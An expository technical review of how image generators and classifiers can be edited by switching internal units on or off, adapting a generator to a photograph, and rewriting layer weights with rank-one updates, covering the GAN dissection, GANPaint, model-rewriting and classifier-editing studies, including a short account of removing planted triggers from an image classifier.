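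In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) chose neurons by a simpler sign, how often each one was active. They generated 30,000 pictures and switched off the neurons that had an activation above zero in 30% of them or fewer. On 1,300 flawed StyleGAN2 faces, doing this in three early layers reduced the FID from 48.9 to 29.6. Switching off 30% of the active neurons at random in the same layers raised it to 178.0. The correction removed distorted hands next to faces and some watermarks from pictures of cats and churches.

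Rare neurons also contribute to variety. Choi and colleagues compared the 2,000 StyleGAN2 faces with the fewest active rare neurons to the 2,000 with the most. The first group scored 0.91 for realism and 0.22 for variety, and the second scored 0.76 and 0.48. Always switching rare neurons off may therefore lose unusual but good pictures. They report FID for the corrected faces but no separate measure of variety.

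### Flaws in diffusion models

More recent work on diffusion models looks for activations that change abruptly during generation. *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* (2025) traces flaws to regions of the picture that develop abnormally from step to step, mainly in one phase, and corrects those regions while the picture is forming.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, apply the correction to a deep layer inside the network. After scaling the activations for the current noise level, their program keeps a running average of each one:

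new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × current value.

The program compares each activation's current value with its old average and flags the 10% that have grown most in proportion. If the average is 2, an activation that jumps to 6 has tripled and is more likely to be flagged than one that rises to 2.2. The program weakens the flagged activations only during the first 40% of the steps, when the picture's overall content takes shape. The flagged activations differ from picture to picture, so this method has no fixed list of faulty units.

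A score for bodily defects such as extra fingers fell from 0.227 to 0.074 in Stable Diffusion XL, which has convolutional layers. In two models built on transformers, it fell from 0.316 to 0.254 and from 0.294 to 0.283. Lim and colleagues also report that weakening the same proportion of activations at random made FID worse, so the result depends on which activations are weakened.

The FID of Stable Diffusion XL hardly changed, from 18.86 to 18.75. Lim and colleagues calculated it from 5,000 pictures made from ordinary prompts rather than pictures selected for their flaws. This small change may therefore better reflect how a repair affects a model's everyday output than the large gains in the GAN studies. The defect score, however, comes from another network and could also fall if the corrected pictures show bodies in less detail. The studies are also not fully independent, because Jaesik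 Choi of KAIST in Korea took part in this one and in all three GAN studies since 2021.

### Choosing the layer, the number of units and when to stop

Layer numbers differ between generators, so grid size is a better guide to where to switch units off. Bau and colleagues removed trees in a layer with an 8 by 8 grid. For flaws, the best results came from stopping at a 16 by 16 grid, which is layer 6 in the Progressive GAN that Tousi and colleagues corrected and layer 3 in Choi's StyleGAN2. Going further damaged the images in both cases. The FID rose sharply when Tousi and colleagues continued to layers 9 and 12. When Choi and colleagues added layer 5, it rose from 29.6 back up to 39.2, backgrounds disappeared and hairstyles changed.

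In the earliest layer, the choice of neurons seems to matter little. When Choi and colleagues switched off neurons in that layer alone, the FID was 44.9 for rare neurons and 43.5 for random ones. In layer 3 alone, it was 31.9 for rare neurons and 55.4 for random ones. A test on the earliest layer is therefore a poor way to check whether a method has found the right neurons.

To remove a single object, an editor can reasonably start by switching off 20 units in one layer, then add more in small steps. Bau and colleagues found that switching off larger sets removed more trees while the buildings remained. When Tousi and colleagues switched off more units to remove a stain in the sky, the stain shrank, but the trees and the church got worse, and the FID rose faster and faster. Choosing neurons too broadly also raises the FID. When Choi and colleagues raised the limit for counting a neuron as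 rare from 30% to 50% of pictures, the FID went from 29.6 to 38.5, and at 70% it was 277.7.

After each step, the editor can measure how much of the object is left and use LPIPS outside the object's region to measure how much the rest of the picture has changed. The editor can stop when another step removes little of the object but noticeably changes everything else. Switching off the same number of random units shows how much change to expect from the number of units alone. The final check needs new latent vectors, because settings tuned on one batch of pictures will look better on that batch than on others. For a repair, the new batch should also include pictures without the flaw, since the same units will be off in those too.

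## Adding objects by switching units on, in generated scenes and in photographs

Insertion forces an object's units to high values, which can make the object appear where there was none. The editor overwrites the units at one or more positions in the grid and runs the remaining layers, f, as usual. The new picture is

x_on = f(k, r_rest),

where k is the list of forced values and r_rest is every activation that the editor leaves alone.

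Forcing 20 units on at one position changes very little of the layer. Layer 4 of the church generator that Bau and colleagues used for their main experiment has 512 units on an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 activations, so the edit replaces about one activation in 1,600. The other 492 units at that position still carry information about the wall, the light and the viewing angle, as do all the units at the surrounding positions.

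### Choosing the values

Switching a unit on requires choosing an activation value, and there is no obvious choice. In the 2018 dissection study, Bau and colleagues used the coverage-weighted averages from their causal search. Suppose a unit's activation is 8 at a position fully covered by a door and 4 at a position half covered by one. The weighted average is (1 × 8 + 0.5 × 4)/1.5 ≈ 6.7, compared with a plain average of 6.

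In the 2020 study of individual units, Bau and colleagues instead set each unit to its 1% threshold from the matching step, which doesn't depend on the object being added. A unit that stays below 5 at 99% of positions is set to 5 for both doors and trees. They also chose the 20 door units differently in the two studies, by the causal search in the first and by IoU alone in the second. The pattern of where doors appear was still much the same, so it probably doesn't depend on the exact values or units.

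### Doors on churches

In the 2018 experiment, Bau and colleagues forced the door units on at a single position. The same 20 numbers produced a different door on each of five buildings, with a size, orientation, material and style that suited the building. On their project page, they contrast a big, heavy door facing left in a stone wall with a small curtain door facing right in a hut. In one picture, the insertion made an existing door larger.

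At most positions, no door appeared. Doors appeared on buildings, particularly where there were already windows or bricks, but not in the sky or on trees.

In a much larger experiment in 2020, Bau and colleagues tried the insertion at every position in 10,000 generated pictures, 640,000 positions in all, and counted the new door pixels with the segmentation network. Existing windows were again among the easiest places to add a door, while adding one to a tree or the sky was nearly impossible. This may be partly because a window is already a framed opening in a wall, so replacing it with a door may take less change than opening up a blank wall. The count of new door pixels doesn't distinguish replacing a window from adding a separate door.

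The count may also miss some doors, because the segmentation network could fail to recognise a door floating in the sky. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the published example of an insertion on a tree shows no new door, but 640,000 positions are too many to check by eye.

### Following the change through later layers

To find out what happens to a failed insertion, Bau and colleagues forced the door units on at individual positions and measured how much the activations changed in every later layer. Because some units normally have much larger activations than others, they divided each unit's change by the average size of that unit's activation, so a change of 0.5 counts as 0.25 for a unit that averages 2 and as 0.05 for one that averages 10. They then averaged these relative changes over all the units in a layer.

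The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, the last before the picture's colours, it was larger when the insertion was near a building than when it was near trees or sky. The size of the insertion itself doesn't explain this difference, because door units are presumably less active in the sky to begin with, so forcing them to the same values probably changes layer 4 at least as much there as on buildings.

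The generator therefore responds to the same values differently depending on what surrounds them, but the trace doesn't show which later units or weights cause the difference. Bau and colleagues also plotted insertions that had a visible effect separately from those that didn't. A gap between the two curves near the end of the network is unsurprising, since a visible change in the picture has to come from a change in the last layers.

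### A learned rule or a lost command

Bau and colleagues interpret the missing doors as evidence that the generator has learned how objects fit together and has a structure that prevents nonsensical pictures, such as a door in the sky. Someone trying to control the picture might see the same result as a fault, because later layers can cancel the edit. Bau and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that their painting tool doesn't always do what the user wants.

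Both readings can be true, but it is less clear how much the generator has learned, because a very simple computation could produce the same result. Suppose a later unit draws a door with strength max(0, door + wall − 5), where "door" and "wall" are the signals it receives. An inserted door signal of 3 on a wall with a signal of 3 gives 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, and a door appears. In the sky, where the wall signal is 0, the sum is −2 and nothing appears. The unit needs both signals, as it would if doors and walls had always come together in training, but no part of it represents the fact that doors don't belong in the sky.

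This unit would also draw a door in the sky if the editor raised the door signal to 6, since 6 + 0 − 5 = 1. If the sky signal strongly suppressed doors instead, doubling the door signal might have no effect. The dissection studies forced each unit to one fixed value, so they don't distinguish these cases. Forcing all 512 units at a position to their door averages would also be a useful test. If this produces a door in the sky, then some of the 492 units that a normal insertion leaves alone must be blocking the door.

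In 2018, Bau and colleagues listed as an open question how the later layers suppress the signal. The 2020 study confirms the pattern on many more pictures but doesn't identify the mechanism. A general inability to draw objects in strange places is probably not the cause, at least in newer generators, because the edited StyleGAN2 church model drew trees growing out of towers.

### Painting with units

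GANPaint, the painting program with the tree eraser, can also add objects. It has a button for each kind of object or material, such as "door", "brick" or "dome", and each button controls 20 units. When the user draws a stroke, the program switches those units on at the positions under the stroke. The user can make several edits to the same scene.

The brush is coarse because each position in the 8 by 8 grid covers a large patch of the picture. The user chooses roughly where an object goes, and the generator fills in the outline and details. In an example from Bau and colleagues, the user paints a dome onto a church and the generator replaces the steeple with it. The result looks natural, but the user didn't ask to remove the steeple and would have no direct way to ask for a dome next to it.

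The original program could edit only pictures that its generator had made, but a later version, GANPaint Studio, accepts photographs. In MIT News' *Teaching artificial intelligence to create visuals with more common sense*, Antonio Torralba, who led the project, says that ordinary drawing programs follow every instruction, while this one may draw nothing if asked to put an object in an impossible place. The public demo accepted only photographs of churches, according to PetaPixel's *This App Uses AI to ‘Paint’ New Things Into Your Photos* (2020).

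### Finding activations that reproduce a photograph

A photograph has no latent vector and no feature maps in the generator, so the program has to invert the generator before it can change any units. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, searched for the input z that minimises

‖x − G(z)‖₁ + 10 × D(x, G(z)).

The first term adds up the pixel differences between the photograph x and the generated picture G(z). D is the difference between the two pictures' activations in a VGG classifier. Including D makes the search preserve visible structure as well as colour.

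Following the gradient of this error back to the latent vector works badly with a deep generator. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found that it works for a DCGAN with 5 layers, but that with a 15-layer Progressive GAN the search soon gets stuck at a poor match. They therefore searched for the activations in layer 4 instead, which gives the program 32,768 numbers to adjust rather than 512.

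They first trained a small network to undo each layer of the generator, then joined these networks into one that estimates a latent vector from a picture. The program runs the early layers on that estimate and learns a small correction to add after each one. A penalty on large corrections keeps the activations close to ones the early layers could have produced.

For images the generator had made, where the true activations are known, the recovered activations had a correlation above 99% with the true ones. Reconstructions of real photographs were much less accurate. They usually kept the rough layout and colours but lost much of the detail, and some objects disappeared.

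Bau and colleagues conclude that these differences come mainly from the generator, since the search works almost perfectly on generated pictures. This conclusion is reasonable but not proven, because a photograph may need unusual activations that the penalty discourages, and the test on generated pictures never requires them.

### Adapting the generator to one photograph

If the generator reconstructs a photograph of a church poorly, adding a door produces an image of a different church with a new door. Bau and colleagues solve this by adapting the generator to each photograph after the edit. The early layers, which determine the objects and their layout, stay fixed. The program changes only the activations of the last few layers, which supply fine detail and colour.

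The edit itself uses the "on" formula from the causal search, with an adjustable strength added:

new activation = (1 − α) × old activation + α × s × p.

Here α is 1 for the object's units at the positions the user painted and 0 everywhere else, p is the unit's average activation for the object, and s is the strength. With p = 6, a strength of 1.5 sets the unit to 9, and a strength of 0 erases the object. The user can choose low, medium or high strength. To copy the appearance of an object in another picture, the program can take p from that picture instead of using the general average. This could change the shape of a dome but not its colour, while trees varied more.

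The program then multiplies each activation in the last layers by 1 + δ, and looks for the values of δ that minimise

L = (difference from the photograph outside the painted area) + 0.1 × Σ δ².

Suppose a late activation is 2.0 and the photograph requires 2.2. Then δ is 0.1, which adds only 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 to the penalty. Doubling the activation would require a δ of 1 and add 0.1. Many small adjustments therefore add little to the penalty, but the program avoids large ones unless they greatly improve the match. Inside the painted area, differing from the photograph adds no penalty, so the new door can replace the old wall.

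A small extra network, trained on this one photograph, produces all the values of δ. Bau and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights of the last layers directly, but the generator then became too sensitive to small changes in its input and produced unrealistic flaws.

The program takes 1,000 steps, which last just under 30 seconds on one graphics processor, and it has to start again after every edit. With only 100 steps, the squared error outside the edit is about four times as large. To keep the tool responsive, the program also adapts a faster version of the generator once, when the user uploads the photograph, and uses it to show a preview, which has more flaws.

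### Ratings of the edited photographs

Bau and colleagues asked 206 online workers to compare this method with six simpler ways of putting the new object into the photograph. Four used standard blending methods to merge the edited region of the generator's picture into the photograph. The other two used the generator's whole picture, either without adaptation or with weights fitted to the unedited photograph. For each alternative, the workers made 1,200 comparisons on 20 edited pictures and chose the more realistic insertion.

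| Alternative | Preferred to the full method |
|---|---|
| Laplacian pyramid blending | 47.2% |
| Poisson blending | 44.2% |
| Error-tolerant compositing | 43.6% |
| Generator without adaptation | 37.4% |
| Generator with weights fitted to the unedited photograph | 33.1% |
| Colour transfer | 16.8% |

The full method beat every alternative, but its lead over the best blending method was small. Even if the 1,200 comparisons had been independent, a result of 47.2% would be just about within the range expected from chance if the two methods were equally good. They weren't independent, because they all came from the same 20 pictures. The evidence that adapting the generator works better than using it unchanged is much stronger. The advantage of adapting it may be larger than it appears in the table, because the workers saw the unadapted generator's version of the edit as the example of what to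 insert.

All the alternatives started with the same unit edit, so the study compares ways of fitting the result into a photograph. It doesn't measure how often an edit produces the requested object, or whether pasting in a door from another photograph would work better.

In *Exploiting Deep Generative Prior for Versatile Image Restoration and Manipulation*, Pan, Zhan and colleagues (2020) also adapted the generator to the photograph, and report that this made reconstructions of real photographs more faithful. They used the method to restore missing colour, detail and patches, and to alter pictures.

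### Objects missing from the generator

Adaptation can keep a car already in a photograph, but the church generator can't add one. To find such gaps, Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones, then compared the area that each class of object covers in each set. The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. A bedroom generator produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps, and a living-room generator left out some coffee tables and ottomans.

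The generator usually left out difficult objects and filled the space with something else, though the researchers had expected that it might distort them. In one test, they gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining room to reproduce, and it turned a table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

Rarity alone doesn't explain the omissions. People are more frequent than fountains in the church photographs, yet Bau and colleagues single out people as a class that the generator underrepresents. GAN training may be part of the reason. A church with nobody in front of it looks realistic, so the discriminator is unlikely to reject any single picture for leaving people out, while a badly drawn person would be easy to detect.

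If an object never appears in the generated pictures, there are no examples to use for finding its units or calculating their values. Even correct values might not help. In the inversion experiments, the program could adjust every activation in layer 4, within the limits of its penalty, and the church generator still left out large human figures, so forcing only 20 units in that layer is unlikely to work. But an object that is only underrepresented may still have usable units.

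Newer generators come closer to the object counts in real images. Bau and colleagues combined the differences for all object classes into one distance, where lower is better. For bedrooms, it was 428.4 for the older WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.57 between two random sets of real bedrooms. StyleGAN still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people, so an editor should compare these counts for any generator before searching for an object's units.

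### Missing concepts and painting in diffusion models

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similar gaps in four diffusion models that make pictures from text. They gave the models captions from real photographs and compared the resulting pictures with the originals. Rather than a fixed list of object classes, they used 32,000 visual features that a separate network had learned from the activations of a vision model. For each feature, they calculated

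δ = 1/(1 + e^−(g − p)),

where g is its average activation in generated pictures and p is its average in photographs. If the two averages are equal, δ is 0.5. If a feature averages 3.0 in photographs but only 0.5 in generated pictures, δ is 0.08, which is below their limit of 0.1 for a suppressed feature.

Suppressed features included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were too common. These results are weaker evidence than the inversion experiments that a model cannot draw something, because a model that rarely draws a bird feeder from a caption might still draw one if an editor changed the right activations.

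Painting with activations also works in diffusion models, though with learned features instead of single units. *One-Step is Enough* has an online demo for painting such features onto pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes a more elaborate tool for SDXL-Turbo, a faster model. The tool works in a layer with a 16 by 16 grid. As with the church doors, the results adapt to their surroundings. For example, a feature for hands held to the face in distress gives a monkey paws on its face.

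Context seems to restrict these features less than it restricted the door units. Goodfire reports that a user can paint an open mouth with no animal around it, but does not report how often such edits work. A new problem is that the text prompt can conflict with what the user has painted. Combining the two gave confusing results in user tests, so the public version uses the prompt only to set the picture's style.

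## Rewriting a rule in the generator's weights

A GANPaint user who wants trees in place of domes has to paint over every church separately. In their 2020 work on model rewriting, Bau and colleagues instead changed the weights of one layer so that the generator draws something new wherever it would have drawn a dome. They call the link between a context and the pattern drawn there a rule. Changing one rule is difficult because the same weights also produce everything else in the picture.

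### A layer as a memory

The usual description of a convolutional layer starts at an output position and collects the inputs that affect it. Bau and colleagues start at an input position and follow its effect forwards. In their example, a layer takes in 512 channels and puts out 256, so each input position has 512 activations. They call this list the key, k. Through three-by-three filters, the key affects nine output positions with 256 channels each, which makes 2,304 numbers. They call this second list the value, v. Arranging the layer's weights in a matrix W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns gives

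v = Wk.

The layer adds the overlapping values from neighbouring positions, then applies its remaining steps, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. None of this changes the computation.

The terms "key" and "value" come from 1970s research on associative memory, which stored pairs of keys and values in a matrix. In a matrix with columns v₁ and v₂, the key (1, 0) retrieves exactly v₁ and the key (0, 1) retrieves exactly v₂, because each key multiplies the other column by zero. This works only for keys at right angles to each other, and if each key is a list of 512 numbers, there can be at most 512 such keys. A generator handles many more contexts than that, so its keys overlap, and changing the value for one usually changes the values for others.

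Two observations suggest that the description fits real generators. A key from one picture closely matches places with a similar meaning in other pictures, and a single value produces a small recognisable shape when every other position is set to zero. The second observation doesn't hold in every layer, so Bau and colleagues looked for suitable layers by generating patches in isolation and using FID to compare them with patches cut from whole pictures. Layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and layers from the fourth onwards in Progressive GAN did best.

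### The smallest change that stores a new pair

Suppose an editor wants the key k* to retrieve a new value, v*. Many matrices would do this, and the best of them is the one that least disturbs the existing keys. If W₀ is the original matrix, W₁ the new one and Δ = W₁ − W₀ the difference, the value for an existing key kᵢ changes by Δkᵢ. The task is then to minimise

Σ ‖Δkᵢ‖², subject to W₁k* = v*.

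The existing keys affect this sum only through the matrix C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of channels tends to be active together. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so kkᵀ is a table of all the products of two entries of k.)

The gradient of the sum is 2ΔC. At the minimum, no further adjustment that respects the condition can reduce the sum. An adjustment respects the condition if it leaves the value for k* alone, which means that each of its rows is at right angles to k*. The gradient can't have any component in those directions, so each of its rows must be a multiple of k*. With Λ as the list of multiples (and the factor of 2 absorbed into it), this gives

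ΔC = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

The condition W₁k* = v* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Every row of the change is a multiple of one vector, d = C⁻¹k*, so the change has rank one. A key at right angles to d keeps its old value exactly. Because d depends on the context and on C but not on the new value, it is the same whether the editor replaces a dome with a spire or with a tree. C is a property of the generator, so the program has to compute it only once.

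To see the effect of C, suppose a memory has stored the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and W₀ is the identity matrix, so each key retrieves itself. Adding up the three tables of products gives C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The editor wants k* = (1, 0) to retrieve v* = (0, 1).

The inverse of C is [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]], so d = (2/3, −1/3). The value for k* has to change by (−1, 1), and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 2/3, so Λ = (−1.5, 1.5). The new matrix is

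W₁ = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]].

A simpler update would run along k* itself and give [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. Both store the new pair, but they affect the other keys differently:

| Key | Original value | After the update along C⁻¹k* | After the update along k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the one to change | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
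| (1, 2), not stored | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |

For the three stored keys, the squared changes add up to 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 with the first update and 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 with the second. The requested change accounts for 2 of each total, so using C reduces the unwanted part from 2 to 1. The key (1, 2) keeps its value because it is at right angles to d.

But this update disturbs the key (0, 1) more than the simpler update would have. The method keeps the total disturbance low but doesn't protect any particular key. A context that occurs in very few pictures adds little to C, so it gets little protection. An editor who cares about a rare object therefore has to check it separately.

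### Nonlinear layers and larger patterns

The formula for Λ assumes that the value is the layer's final output. In a real generator, the layer also adds constants, rescales the result and removes negative numbers, so no simple formula gives Λ. Bau and colleagues keep the direction d and search for the Λ that minimises

‖v* − f(k*; W₀ + Λdᵀ)‖,

where f is the whole layer, including the extra steps. In the example layer, the search adjusts 2,304 numbers instead of all 1.2 million weights.

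A new object usually covers several positions, each with its own key. For S keys, the program can use S directions, dᵢ = C⁻¹kᵢ, and look for a change of the form

W₀ + Λ₁d₁ᵀ + Λ₂d₂ᵀ + … + Λ_S d_Sᵀ.

Each additional direction makes it easier to match the requested pattern but gives the change more ways to affect other contexts. The program therefore reduces a large set of keys to a few directions, often just one. It first multiplies the keys by C^(−1/2), which shrinks the combinations of channels that are strong in ordinary pictures. It then finds the direction in which the selected keys are strongest and multiplies that direction by C^(−1/2) again. With a single key, the result is C⁻¹k*, as in the original formula, except for its length.

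In the main experiments, the program adjusts all the layer's weights for ten steps instead of adjusting Λ directly. It then discards every part of the change outside the allowed directions, and repeats this process for about 2,000 steps.

### Copy, paste and context

A user doesn't need to know about keys or matrices to make an edit. In one example from Bau and colleagues, the user wants horses to wear hats:

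1. Copy: the user brushes over a rider's helmet in a generated picture. The program stores the layer's output there as the new value.
2. Paste: the user places the helmet on a horse's head in another picture. The layer's input at that place supplies the keys to change.
3. Context: the user marks the heads of several other horses. The program uses the keys at those places to compute d, which determines where else the change applies.

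Running on one graphics processor, the program changes a rule in about eight seconds. Afterwards the generator puts hats on horses of various sizes and poses. Bau and colleagues say neither the training photographs nor the original generator's pictures showed horses with hats.

They used the same interface to lengthen horses' tails, replace the main windows of churches with wall, and remove earrings. Another edit removed the trees in front of churches but left the generator able to draw trees beside them, whereas switching off tree units everywhere would remove those too. The tree edit needed ten directions. An edit to remove glasses needed three, but it left some of the side pieces and the distortion behind the lenses.

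The published examples probably make these edits look more reliable than they are. For each edit, Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and printed the twelve that best matched the chosen context. The edit should have its strongest effect on these pictures, so they give little idea of how it works on weaker matches or affects unrelated scenes.

### Domes, spires, trees and smiles

Bau and colleagues measured three edits to StyleGAN2 generators on 10,000 pictures each, comparing their method with versions that lack some of its restrictions. Two edits replaced church domes, one with pointed spires and the other with trees, and the third added smiles to faces. The table gives the share of smiling faces or changed dome pixels, followed by the LPIPS distance outside the edited region.

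| Method | Smiles | Domes to spires | Domes to trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.37%, 0.04 | 92.03%, 0.02 | 48.65%, 0.03 |
| Context from one picture only | 82.12%, 0.05 | 90.14%, 0.04 | 39.72%, 0.03 |
| Λ adjusted directly | 87.44%, 0.14 | 80.03%, 0.10 | 59.43%, 0.13 |
| One layer, any direction | 90.94%, 0.30 | 80.69%, 0.29 | 41.32%, 0.45 |
| All weights of the generator | 85.78%, 0.40 | 41.16%, 0.36 | 10.16%, 0.31 |

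Restricting the weight change to a few directions accounts for most of the reduction in side effects. Changing one layer without this restriction is nearly as disruptive as retraining the whole generator, and in the tree experiment it is more disruptive. With the restriction, the distance outside the edited region falls to between 0.02 and 0.04. Marking context in several pictures helps most with trees, where it raises the share of changed pixels from about 40% to 49%.

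The results for Λ are harder to explain, because adjusting it directly searches for the same kind of change as the full method but gives more smiles and trees, fewer spires, and larger side effects in all three cases. How narrow an edit is therefore depends partly on how the search proceeds, not only on which directions are allowed.

The 92% for spires is less impressive than it sounds, because a dome pixel counted as changed to a spire if the segmentation network now labeled it as part of a building. A dome that became a flat roof or a plain tower would also count. The 49% for trees is a stricter measure because trees have their own class. The spire edit also used ten directions, while the tree edit was a rank-one change.

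Before the edit, 78.37% of the faces smiled. The net increase in smiling faces was a little over a quarter of the rest. This may understate the edit's effect, because it was meant to replace closed lips with an open-mouthed smile, and the measurement probably misses closed smiles that become open.

Online workers also judged whether the edited pictures looked more realistic than other versions, with 1,000 judgements for each comparison. They chose the unedited church over the one with spires in 63.8% of cases, and the unedited face over the one with an edited smile in 50.9%. They chose churches made by retraining all the weights over those made with the full method in only 27.1% of cases. The researchers left out the tree edit because they didn't intend it to look realistic.

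All the StyleGAN2 pictures used a setting that pulls each scene halfway towards the generator's average, which improves quality but reduces variety. An edit may therefore do worse on the unusual scenes that this setting makes rare. Retraining all the weights was also a weak baseline, because it used only a handful of examples and had no special protection against memorising them.

### Removing watermarks

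The church generator sometimes produced text resembling stock-photo watermarks, across the middle of the picture or along the bottom. Bau and colleagues used this flaw to compare a weight edit with switching units off. They marked the text in ten generated pictures and selected the 60 units most characteristic of the marked regions. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures.

| Edit | In the middle | At the bottom |
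|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units off | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one change to the weights | 0 | 0 |

Switching off 60 units also distorted other parts of the pictures, while the rank-one change left the main content nearly the same. Switching off 30 units sets 30 columns of the matrix W to zero, which affects every context that uses any of those units. The rank-one change affects a context only to the extent that its key contains one particular combination of channels.

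The weight edit still depended on the units, because its target was one picture from which switching off 30 units had removed the watermark. Bau and colleagues expected a rank-one change to imitate that result only roughly, but they found that it worked better than switching off the units, including on the text at the bottom.

However, they chose the units by activation alone, and the causal search from the dissection study might have found a better set. They also showed examples of the damage to the rest of the picture but didn't measure it. No watermarks appeared in 1,000 pictures, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

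### Reversing the link between windows and reflections

In the last experiment, Bau and colleagues tried to reverse a relationship between two distant parts of a scene. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, switching on units that add a window to a wall also makes shiny tabletops reflect more light, and removing the window weakens the reflection.

The researchers generated 15 kitchens in two versions, one with window units on and one with them off. A user then marked the areas far from the windows where the light differed. The program adjusted one layer's weights so that these areas became dark in the version with windows and bright in the version without. Every ten steps, it reduced the total change to its strongest single direction. This direction came from the search rather than from the formula C⁻¹k*. The researchers repeated the search in each layer and kept the result from layer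 6, which matched the targets best.

In the edited generator, adding a window made the reflection weaker and removing it made the reflection stronger. This is striking because nobody gave the generator a model of light, and changing one direction of one layer was enough to reverse the effect. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the reversal works in new kitchens.

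A successful edit also doesn't prove that the generator stores the relationship in layer 6, only that the relationship can be changed there. Suppose earlier layers raise the brightness of the table by 1 when there is a window. An edit in layer 6 that subtracts 2 under the same condition gives a net change of −1, even though the earlier layers still add 1.

### Changing shapes

Copying and pasting can put an existing object in a new place, but it can't easily give a cat curly ears if the generator has never produced any. A later method by Wang, Bau and Zhu (*Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, 2022) lets the user reshape about ten generated pictures by dragging points, then adjusts the weights until the generator produces the reshaped versions from the same latent vectors.

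Ten pictures are so few that the generator could memorise them. The early layers of a StyleGAN mainly control shape, while the later ones control colour and texture, so Wang and colleagues prevent memorisation by keeping the latent vector for the early layers and changing it for the later ones. This gives a cat with the same outline but different fur. The user's reshaping still fits the new cat, so each edited picture provides any number of examples.

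The 2020 method did badly at this task. The researchers measured the LPIPS distance between the reshaped region the user wanted and the one the generator drew. For cats, the 2020 method scored 0.53 with either a rank-1 or a rank-50 change, while the researchers' own rank-50 change to one layer scored 0.30. For horses, the 2020 method scored 0.52 at rank 1 and 0.51 at rank 50, against 0.30 for the researchers' method. For houses, it scored 0.61 and 0.58, against 0.37. The researchers attribute the failure to the older method's goal, which was designed for copying and pasting.

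These results also weaken one lesson of the 2020 experiments. With the varied examples, retraining all the weights matched the requested shapes slightly better than changing one layer, with distances of 0.28 for cats, 0.25 for horses and 0.36 for houses, and didn't noticeably increase the changes elsewhere. Restricting the edit is therefore one way to protect the rest of the picture, and giving the program more varied examples is another. The restricted edit still takes up only about 0.6 megabytes instead of 60, which matters when storing many edits. Both kinds of edit take 20 to 40 minutes, compared with eight seconds for copying and pasting.

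Some edits failed or only partly worked. When the examples showed a cat with only its left ear reshaped, the edited generator couldn't produce the shape. The researchers then hid the right half of every example, and the generator reshaped both ears. It seems to handle the two ears together, so an editor can't easily change one alone. An attempt to turn windows into hourglass shapes affected only a few windows, and star-shaped stickers on cats' foreheads came out blurry.

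### Rewriting classifiers

The same update works on networks that only label pictures. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) wanted a VGG-16 classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They covered the road in one photograph of a police van with a snow texture, then made the key for the snow retrieve the value for the original road. The classifier then made fewer mistakes on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning (continuing the ordinary training) on the same example didn't help.

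Treating snow as road could harm classes such as "ski", for which snow is useful evidence. Santurkar and colleagues found that accuracy on the 246 test photographs containing snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct classifications. The small drop is reassuring about snow in general, but the sample is too small to rule out a larger effect on one class.

They also edited CLIP, which could mistake a household object for an iPod if the object had a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. They corrected all of these errors in their test by making the key for the text retrieve the value for a blank area. In larger tests with artificially altered photographs, edits based on three examples from one class often corrected more than 20% of the errors in other classes, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those other classes than it corrected. For these results, the researchers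 chose settings on separate validation pictures and excluded any that lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points.

A more recent application removes faults planted in a classifier. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, trained classifiers on data in which a small trigger pattern came with a false label. An ImageNet classifier then gave the false label to 87.24% of test pictures with the trigger. The researchers took one picture with the trigger and a clean copy, and edited the weights so that the key from the triggered picture retrieved the value from the clean one. This lowered the rate to 1.61%, while overall accuracy fell from 69.05% to 66.77%. With 20 pairs of pictures, the rate was 0.12% and accuracy was 68.84%. Fine-tuning on 20 clean pictures left the rate at 21.86%.

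The best layer to edit varied by case, so Yang and colleagues estimate which layer contributes most to the error, edit it, and estimate again. With one pair of pictures, editing only the last convolutional layer left the trigger working in 3.01% of cases but preserved slightly more accuracy.

They argue that rank-one edits are better suited to such repairs than to teaching a network about new conditions, because the trigger appeared in the training data and C already includes its keys. If a new key lies partly outside what C covers, the formula may disturb other associations. This is avoidable in a purely linear memory. If every stored key is a multiple of (1, 0), for example, an editor can change the value for (1, 1) using only the second number, without changing the value for any stored key. But C then has no inverse, so the edit has to be calculated differently. A new key estimated from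 one unfamiliar picture may also be inaccurate, and no calculation with C can correct that.

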